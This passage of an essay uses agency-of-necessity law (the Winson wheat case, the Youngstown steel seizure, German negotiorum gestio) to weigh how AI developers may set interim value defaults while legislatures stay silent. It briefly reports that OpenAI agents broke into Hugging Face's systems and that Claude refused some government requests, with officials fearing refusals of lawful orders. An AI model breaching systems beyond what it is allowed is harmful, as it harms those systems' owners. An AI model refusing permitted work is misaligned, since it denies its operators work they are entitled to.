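The communication requirement obliges an agent to ask the principal, who may not reply. A developer that asks a legislature a question in good time may hear nothing, or may get an answer it thinks is badly mistaken. In the leading English case on silence, a state corporation that owned a shipload of wheat knew what was happening and gave no instructions.

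### The wheat in Manila

On 21 January 1975 the Winson, a bulk carrier taking American wheat to India, ran aground on a reef in the South China Sea. The wheat belonged to the Food Corporation of India, which bought food abroad for the Indian government. The next day the ship's managers hired salvors on Lloyd's standard terms to save both ship and cargo, and nobody later disputed that the emergency justified this. Lord Diplock described what happened next in the House of Lords case *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)* (1981).

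The salvors had to lighten the Winson, so they took off 15,429 tons of wheat and carried it 420 miles to Manila in six loads, which arrived between 10 February and 20 April. Rose's *From Bailment to Bailment* puts the full cargo at 37,100 tons. Wheat left in the open would soon have spoiled and the salvors had no storage of their own, so they hired a ship in the harbour and a bonded warehouse on shore. In April, fighting between North and South Vietnam stopped the work at the reef, and the Winson became a total loss with the rest of the wheat still on board.

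The Food Corporation knew all along where its wheat was and why it was there. On 25 February the salvors asked it to take delivery, and it did not reply, according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *China Pacific S.A. v. Food Corporation of India (The Winson)*. It did not finish collecting the wheat until 5 August. It then refused to pay storage charges incurred before 24 April, the day it learned that the shipowner had abandoned the voyage. The disputed charges came to $110,982.

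The corporation argued that the shipowner had the right to hold the wheat until the voyage ended, so the shipowner should pay. It also argued that the communication requirement prevented anyone from becoming its agent of necessity, because it had been slow to answer letters but never out of reach. The Court of Appeal accepted this and ruled against the salvors, but the House of Lords restored their victory at trial.

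Diplock reasoned that the salvors were looking after somebody else's goods and owed the owner a duty of care. A person with that duty can charge the owner the reasonable cost of fulfilling it. He does not have to show that the owner was unreachable, because the owner's "failure to give any instructions when apprised of the situation is sufficient".

The salvors had hired the storage in their own names and owed the money themselves. If they had hired it in the corporation's name, the warehouse keepers might have tried to sue the corporation directly. Diplock said it "may be" that the salvors would then have had to show they could not communicate with the owner. He was tentative because he did not need to decide the point, but the Court of Appeal relied on the distinction in The Choko Star in 1990.

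Because it stayed silent, the corporation therefore had to pay for keeping its wheat dry, but the salvors were not entitled to sell the wheat or sign contracts in the corporation's name. They had kept paying because nobody would tell them to stop. The UK Supreme Court has since explained that the silence mattered because, if the owner had given instructions, the salvors could have followed them and been rid of the responsibility.

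An owner can also reply without giving a usable answer. In an 1874 case that the UK Supreme Court discussed in the same judgment, a Mr Swaffield's horse arrived by train at Sandy late at night, and the railway company put it in a livery stable. He did not collect it the next morning and refused to give instructions unless the company took full responsibility for storing and delivering the horse from the moment it arrived. After four months the company took the horse to his farm and sued him for the stable bill. The company won because its only alternative had been to leave the horse at the station or in the road.

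### A default until somebody answers

A developer that has asked a legislature about a value decision and heard nothing is in much the same position as the salvors. People are already using its model, which has to respond to them somehow. The developer may set a reasonable default in the meantime, but the legislature's silence doesn't authorize it to settle the question. Legislators who knew about the default and said nothing cannot fairly complain that the developer set one.

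Suppose a company trains its model to set out the main positions on abortion without giving its own opinion. If Congress says nothing for two years, the company can keep the policy, but it can't claim in its values document that the public has endorsed the policy, or treat the matter as closed when a legislature later takes it up.

Diplock's rule helps an agent only if the principal knew the facts. The Food Corporation did, because it had telexes from Manila about its wheat. A developer that puts a long values document on its website and waits has told legislators much less. It should send the relevant committee the question, the default it intends to use, and the date the default takes effect.

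A critic could object that the salvors had nowhere else to put the wheat, while a developer chose to release its model and makes money from it. The UK Supreme Court dealt with a similar complaint in 2012. After a customer missed a payment, a shipowner withdrew his tanker with the customer's cargo still on board. The customer argued that the owner should bear the cost because he had created the situation for his own commercial reasons. The court disagreed, because the contract allowed the owner to withdraw the ship and he still had to look after the cargo until the customer took it back.

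So someone who makes a lawful commercial choice can still act as a caretaker afterwards. But that customer had loaded the cargo himself, whereas the public never asked an AI company to take charge of its moral disagreements. The objection therefore still has some force, and it is a reason to expect a developer's default to be more modest than a warehouse bill.

### Truman and the steel mills

Silence can also follow a much larger action than renting a warehouse. In April 1952, the United States was fighting in Korea and its steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the troops. A few hours before the strike was due, he ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

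Truman told Congress about the seizure the next morning. Twelve days later he wrote again to say that Congress could reject it, but Congress did nothing. The steel companies sued, and on 2 June the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that the seizure was unlawful.

Truman had promptly told his principal, Congress, and promised to obey it, as an agent of necessity should. Justice Hugo Black, who wrote for the court, thought this was irrelevant. The Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress alone, and a president's part in lawmaking is to recommend bills and veto them. Black did not think Congress could lose that power just because earlier presidents had taken over businesses without its permission.

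Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result but relied more on the history. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a general power to seize plants in emergency strikes. A version of the proposal lost in the House by more than three to one. Legislators wanted presidents to ask Congress each time they needed to seize a plant. Truman had therefore acted against Congress's earlier answer, which its silence in April did not change.

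Truman also had time to ask Congress, since the union first gave notice of a strike on 18 December 1951, sixteen weeks before the seizure. He used that time to seek a settlement, which was sensible, and the union put off its strike while he tried. But he could also have asked Congress for a power to use if the talks failed. The government admitted that it had not followed the statutes that allowed some seizures. It described the procedure in one of them as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis, which may have been true by April.

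Truman's first message also made Congress's silence harder to interpret. He told Congress that he did not think immediate action was essential, so its failure to reply can hardly count as approval.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson's dissent, joined by two colleagues, is the best judicial defence of an interim measure. He compared the seizure to a court order that keeps everything as it is until the judges can hear the case. Congress had paid for weapons and passed laws against inflation. Truman had kept the steel coming so that these programmes would survive until Congress could decide what to do, and he had accepted its decision in advance. Vinson thought that if a president could only send Congress a message and wait, there might be nothing left to save by the time it answered.

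The argument is strong, but taking control of an industry is hard to describe as keeping things as they are. The seizure was also open-ended. Truman's order kept it in force until the Secretary of Commerce judged it no longer necessary, so if Congress stayed silent, the government kept the mills. Frankfurter expressly left open whether a president could seize them for a "short, explicitly temporary period", ending automatically unless Congress approved. Silence would then have ended the seizure, so a president who had acted without permission would have had a strong reason to get an answer.

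Youngstown concerned the division of power within a government. A developer that decides how its own model talks is not seizing anyone's property and does not need an Act of Congress. But if Congress's silence could not give an elected president in wartime the authority to act for the nation, it is hard to see how it could give that authority to a company.

### Whether silence is consent

Others think that a legislature has agreed to a practice if it knows about it and leaves it alone. American law gives this view some support, including in Youngstown itself. Frankfurter accepted that a practice could become part of a president's lawful power if presidents had followed it without a break for a long time, and Congress had known about it and never questioned it. His example was United States v. Midwest Oil Co. (1915), in which the court upheld the presidential practice of temporarily closing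 public land that Congress had opened to private claims. Presidents had done this 252 times in 80 years.

Justice Robert Jackson wrote that where Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, its "inertia, indifference or quiescence" may sometimes enable a president to act alone, at least in practice. Similarly, in private law, a principal who learns everything his agent has done, and says nothing when a reasonable person would object, may be treated as having ratified it.

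A developer could argue that Congress has known since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 that companies choose what chatbots will and won't say. Its members have questioned the companies' executives at hearings. They legislated on intimate images when they cared enough to, and they could have legislated on the rest. It seems unfair for legislators to watch for years, let the companies take the blame for every hard choice, and then accuse them of usurping the public's role.

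This argument has some merit, but a handful of years is short beside 80, and each new model raises questions that nobody could have accepted by staying silent before. It is also risky to infer an intention from Congress's silence. A merchant who ignores a letter has decided to ignore it, but Congress may be silent because its two chambers disagree. Suppose the House passes a bill to make chatbots stricter than a company's default, and the Senate passes one to make them more lenient. Neither becomes law, so the default survives even though both chambers voted to change it.

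Congress has also given some sign that it does not want to leave AI unregulated. For example, the Senate voted almost unanimously to let states keep regulating it.

Silence is better evidence of consent the more clearly legislators knew about the default, the longer they left it alone, and the more easily they could have changed it. A developer that reports the same narrow policy to the same committee every year for five years, and hears no complaint, can reasonably claim more support for it than one whose policy a journalist discovered last week. It has good reason to continue the policy, but if the committee objects in the sixth year, the earlier silence does not entitle it to ignore the objection.

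### When the owner says no

English judges have rarely had to decide what happens when an agent asks and the owner refuses, since in most of the shipping cases the master never asked. Lawyers in continental Europe have thought about it more. Their legal systems have general rules, inherited from Roman law and called negotiorum gestio, for people who manage somebody else's affairs without being told to.

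The Draft Common Frame of Reference, a model for private law that a large group of European legal scholars published in 2009, restates these rules but has no legal force. Article V.-1:101 covers a person who acts mainly to benefit someone else and either has a reasonable ground for acting or gets that person's approval afterwards. The helper has no reasonable ground if he had a reasonable opportunity to discover the other person's wishes and did not take it, or if he knows or ought to know that his help goes against those wishes.

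The German Civil Code divides the matter up as follows:

| Section | Rule |
|---|---|
| 677 | The helper must act in the principal's interests, having regard to what the principal actually wants or would presumably want. |
| 678 | If the helper should have realised that the principal did not want his help, he must pay for any resulting damage, even if he did the work carefully. |
| 679 | The principal's objection does not count if, without the help, he would fail to perform in time a duty that is in the public interest, or a legal duty to maintain somebody. |
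| 680 | A helper who is trying to avert an imminent danger to the principal answers only for deliberate harm and gross negligence. |
| 681 | The helper must tell the principal as soon as he practicably can, and must wait for a decision unless waiting would be dangerous. |

Suppose a man sees water running under the front door of a neighbour who is on holiday. He may turn off the water at once, since waiting would ruin her floors. Then he must tell her and let her decide whether to replace the old boiler that burst. If she says her brother is on the way and tells him to leave the house alone, he must do so. If he brings in his own plumber anyway and the plumber cracks a tile, the man must pay for it, however skilled the plumber was.

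The rules in sections 678 and 681 are hard on a developer with strong convictions. When nobody knows what the principal wants, what a sensible person would want is useful evidence, but it cannot override the principal's refusal. If a developer asks a legislature whether chatbots may form romantic attachments with adults and the legislature says no, the developer cannot keep the feature on the ground that a better-informed legislature would have allowed it.

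Section 679 makes a narrow exception. If a landowner refuses to clear a fallen tree from a public road, someone else may clear it despite his objection, because he owes the public a safe road. The equivalent for an AI company would be a duty that already binds the government. If an official asked a company to let its model design biological weapons, the company could point to the convention that bans them. But section 679 applies only to the performance of a legal duty, so a developer's belief that the public is wrong about abortion would not qualify.

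These rules don't force anyone to help. A neighbour who thinks the brother is a terrible plumber may refuse to hold his ladder. An agent who refuses an instruction does not impose his own decision on the owner as an agent who sells the cargo does. This difference is important in the second of two American disputes from 2026.

### OpenAI asks for rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for binding national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Within days President Trump rejected guardrails on AI, according to the Axios article *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and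 nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

OpenAI deserves some credit for asking in public for rules that would bind it as well as its rivals. It also had its own reasons to ask. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems two months earlier, and a senator opened an investigation into the breach that same week. National rules can also suit a large company better than a different law in every state. And the safety rules OpenAI asked for would leave it free to decide what its models say about religion or abortion.

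There is more to Trump's position than the headline suggests. Voters chose him and can punish his party, but nobody elected OpenAI. He also said he would never "stifle" AI, and it is reasonable to fear that hasty rules would slow American companies more than they would make them careful.

Still, on Black's account of the Constitution, Trump gave OpenAI a forecast of how he would treat a bill. His rejection made an answer from Congress less likely, because Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each house. But it was not Congress's answer, and OpenAI could keep asking legislators.

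The accord also leaves value questions unanswered. It commits the companies to checking themselves, and an auditor can report whether a company follows its own policy on erotica without judging whether the policy is right. A developer that cites the accord as its authority on values would be claiming permission it had not received.

OpenAI asked for rules and didn't get them, but it can still follow them voluntarily. Some rules work only if every company obeys them, and it would be unreasonable to expect OpenAI to adopt those alone. But if a rule would work for one company, a refusal to make it compulsory is a poor reason not to adopt it.

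### Anthropic and the Department of War

In the other dispute, the executive branch gave a very definite answer. Anthropic sold Claude to the US military and allowed its use for weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations (RedState, *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026). Its contracts ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

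In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors could not use them for department work either.

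Anthropic had two reasons for its limits, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). It thought that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that mass surveillance using AI could threaten Americans' privacy. Both are serious reasons, and Anthropic knows its own model's weaknesses better than any general.

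The department's case was serious too. Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. Anthropic had also raised concerns about Claude's part in a sensitive overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Officials worried that a commander might give a lawful order in the middle of an operation and the software would not carry it out, though they did not accuse Anthropic of sabotage.

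Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts under two statutes, and the courts ruled differently. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found one designation unlawful. The statute in her case defines a supply chain risk as something an "adversary" might do, and she saw no real basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its model. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she concluded that the government wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government.

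On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind it covers "any person" who might manipulate how a product works. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. He saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the statute applied regardless of motive. He also rejected the claim that the department had punished Anthropic for its opinions. In his view, the department acted because Anthropic refused the contract terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think Congress had meant to treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

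Neither court decided whether an AI system should choose whom to kill, but some members of Congress wanted to. In March Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would write limits much like Anthropic's into law. Until Congress votes, the bill shows only what its sponsor wants, but she at least put the question to the body entitled to settle it.

### Whether an executive can answer for the public

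Hegseth's demand might look like an instruction from the public that Anthropic disobeyed. He served an elected president, and the military belongs to the nation. The phrase "any lawful use" also leaves the limits to the legislature, because it covers everything the law allows and nothing more. On this view, the department was asking a private company to stop adding its own restrictions to those the people's representatives had chosen.

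Much of what is lawful is lawful only because Congress has never considered it. Most of America's surveillance law dates from before software could read and summarise millions of people's messages. If "lawful" includes everything that legislators have not yet forbidden, the department treated their silence as permission. Anthropic treated the same silence as a reason to hold back until legislators decided.

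Of the two, Anthropic's reading is closer to what an agent of necessity may do. The company withheld a service and said so openly, and the department could buy from somebody else. If Congress later authorises such surveillance, Anthropic can drop the restriction, but nobody can give people back the privacy they have lost in the meantime. These reasons support its position only as an interim one. If a company kept the same limits after Congress had debated and authorised those uses, it would be acting on its own conscience. It would be free to do so, but it could no longer say that it was waiting for the public to decide.

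The department was also speaking as a customer. Any customer may refuse to buy a product that won't do what they want, so the department could stop using Claude without settling who represents the public. But the wider order, which barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, was an exercise of public power and so needed a statute to authorize it. The judges were arguing about whether such a statute existed.

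Jackson's opinion in Youngstown suggests how much weight a developer should give to an executive's answer. He sorted a president's actions into those Congress has authorised, those on which it has said nothing, and those it has forbidden, and thought the president's authority was greatest in the first group and weakest in the last. A developer could sort a minister's instructions the same way. It should treat an instruction that rests on a clear statute as the public's answer, and give very little weight to one that contradicts a statute. If the legislature has been silent, the executive's view is the provisional opinion of an elected government, which is better evidence of what the public wants than the developer's own guess.

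An executive's great advantage is that it can answer quickly. Hegseth made a formal determination within a week of meeting Amodei. Jackson saw the appeal of relying on a president, "a single head in whose choice the whole Nation has a part", but still thought that free government depended on laws made by parliamentary deliberation. The answer can also depend on which office the developer asks. In September 2026 the president left companies to police themselves, six months after one of his own secretaries had penalised a company for a limit it had set itself.

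### What a developer owes in the meantime

An agent who has asked and received no answer still has duties while waiting. The Draft Common Frame of Reference requires a helper to take reasonable care, act as the principal would probably wish, keep the principal informed, and seek consent for further steps. Together with section 681 of the German code and the American and English cases, these duties give a developer a fairly complete set of rules for an interim default.

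The default should do no more than the problem requires, and the developer should be able to undo its effects as well as the change to the software. Votes cast on a chatbot's advice, for example, can't be undone, so in the weeks before an election a modest default might have the model explain the candidates' positions without recommending one. Refusal is not always the smallest step, especially in a conversation about suicide.

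The developer should give notice before the default takes effect if it can, and promptly afterwards if it can't. A useful notice states what the developer decided, what it considered and rejected, who the default affects, and how to object. The developer should send it to someone whose job is to read it.

An AI company should also keep asking. The salvors' request in February went unanswered while more wheat was still arriving, and Truman wrote to Congress twice in a fortnight. A company need not ask that often, but it should ask again when something changes, such as when a new Congress meets or its model becomes able to do what it previously could only discuss. It could also adopt Frankfurter's idea and announce that a default will lapse on a fixed date. The model must still do something after that date, so the notice should say what will replace the default. The company should choose a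 replacement it would not want to keep, so that it does not gain from continued silence.

Finally, the developer should stop deciding for the public once the public has decided. The handover can take time, and the European drafters forbid a helper to abandon the job without good reason. If a legislature changes the rules on how chatbots handle threats of suicide, the company should keep its safeguards running until the new ones work. It may also argue that the legislature was wrong, go to court, or withdraw the product. The salvors of the Food Corporation's wheat may well have thought the corporation was managing it badly, but they had to hand it over when the corporation finally sent for it.

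### Authority granted in advance

These duties are burdensome, and two careful companies could apply them differently. Salvage law had the same problem. When a ship's master could make salvage contracts for cargo owners only out of necessity, people had to work out afterwards whether he could have reached the owners in time. Article 6(2) of the 1989 Salvage Convention removed that question by giving the master and the shipowner standing authority to make these contracts for the owner of any property on board.

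The states that agreed to this limited the master's authority to salvage contracts, so he cannot use it to sell the cargo. Under Article 7 of the Convention, a court can annul or change a contract if danger or undue influence produced unfair terms, or if the payment is far too large or too small for the work. Conventus Law adds that if the shipowner later agrees to an unreasonable place for handing back the cargo, that side agreement may not bind the cargo owner. Article 8 addresses the kind of silence the salvors met in Manila by requiring owners to take their property back once it is safe and the salvor reasonably asks them to.

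A legislature could do something similar for AI. It could list the subjects on which a developer may set a default without asking first, require the developer to publish each default, and let a court or regulator set aside any that went too far. It could decide other subjects, such as surveillance, itself. In the United States, the First Amendment would limit how far such a law could regulate a model's opinions, but that limit matters less for a law that permits defaults than for one that dictates them.

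The legislature could also say in advance what its silence will mean. An American company that wants to test a new drug on people must send its plan to the Food and Drug Administration, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Silence counts as permission because Congress chose that rule and the agency employs people to read the plans. A regulator could handle proposed changes to a values document the same way, with a longer period for harder questions.

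Until a legislature passes such a law, each developer has to justify its own defaults case by case. English shipmasters had to do the same for nearly five years after The Choko Star, until the Convention became part of English law.
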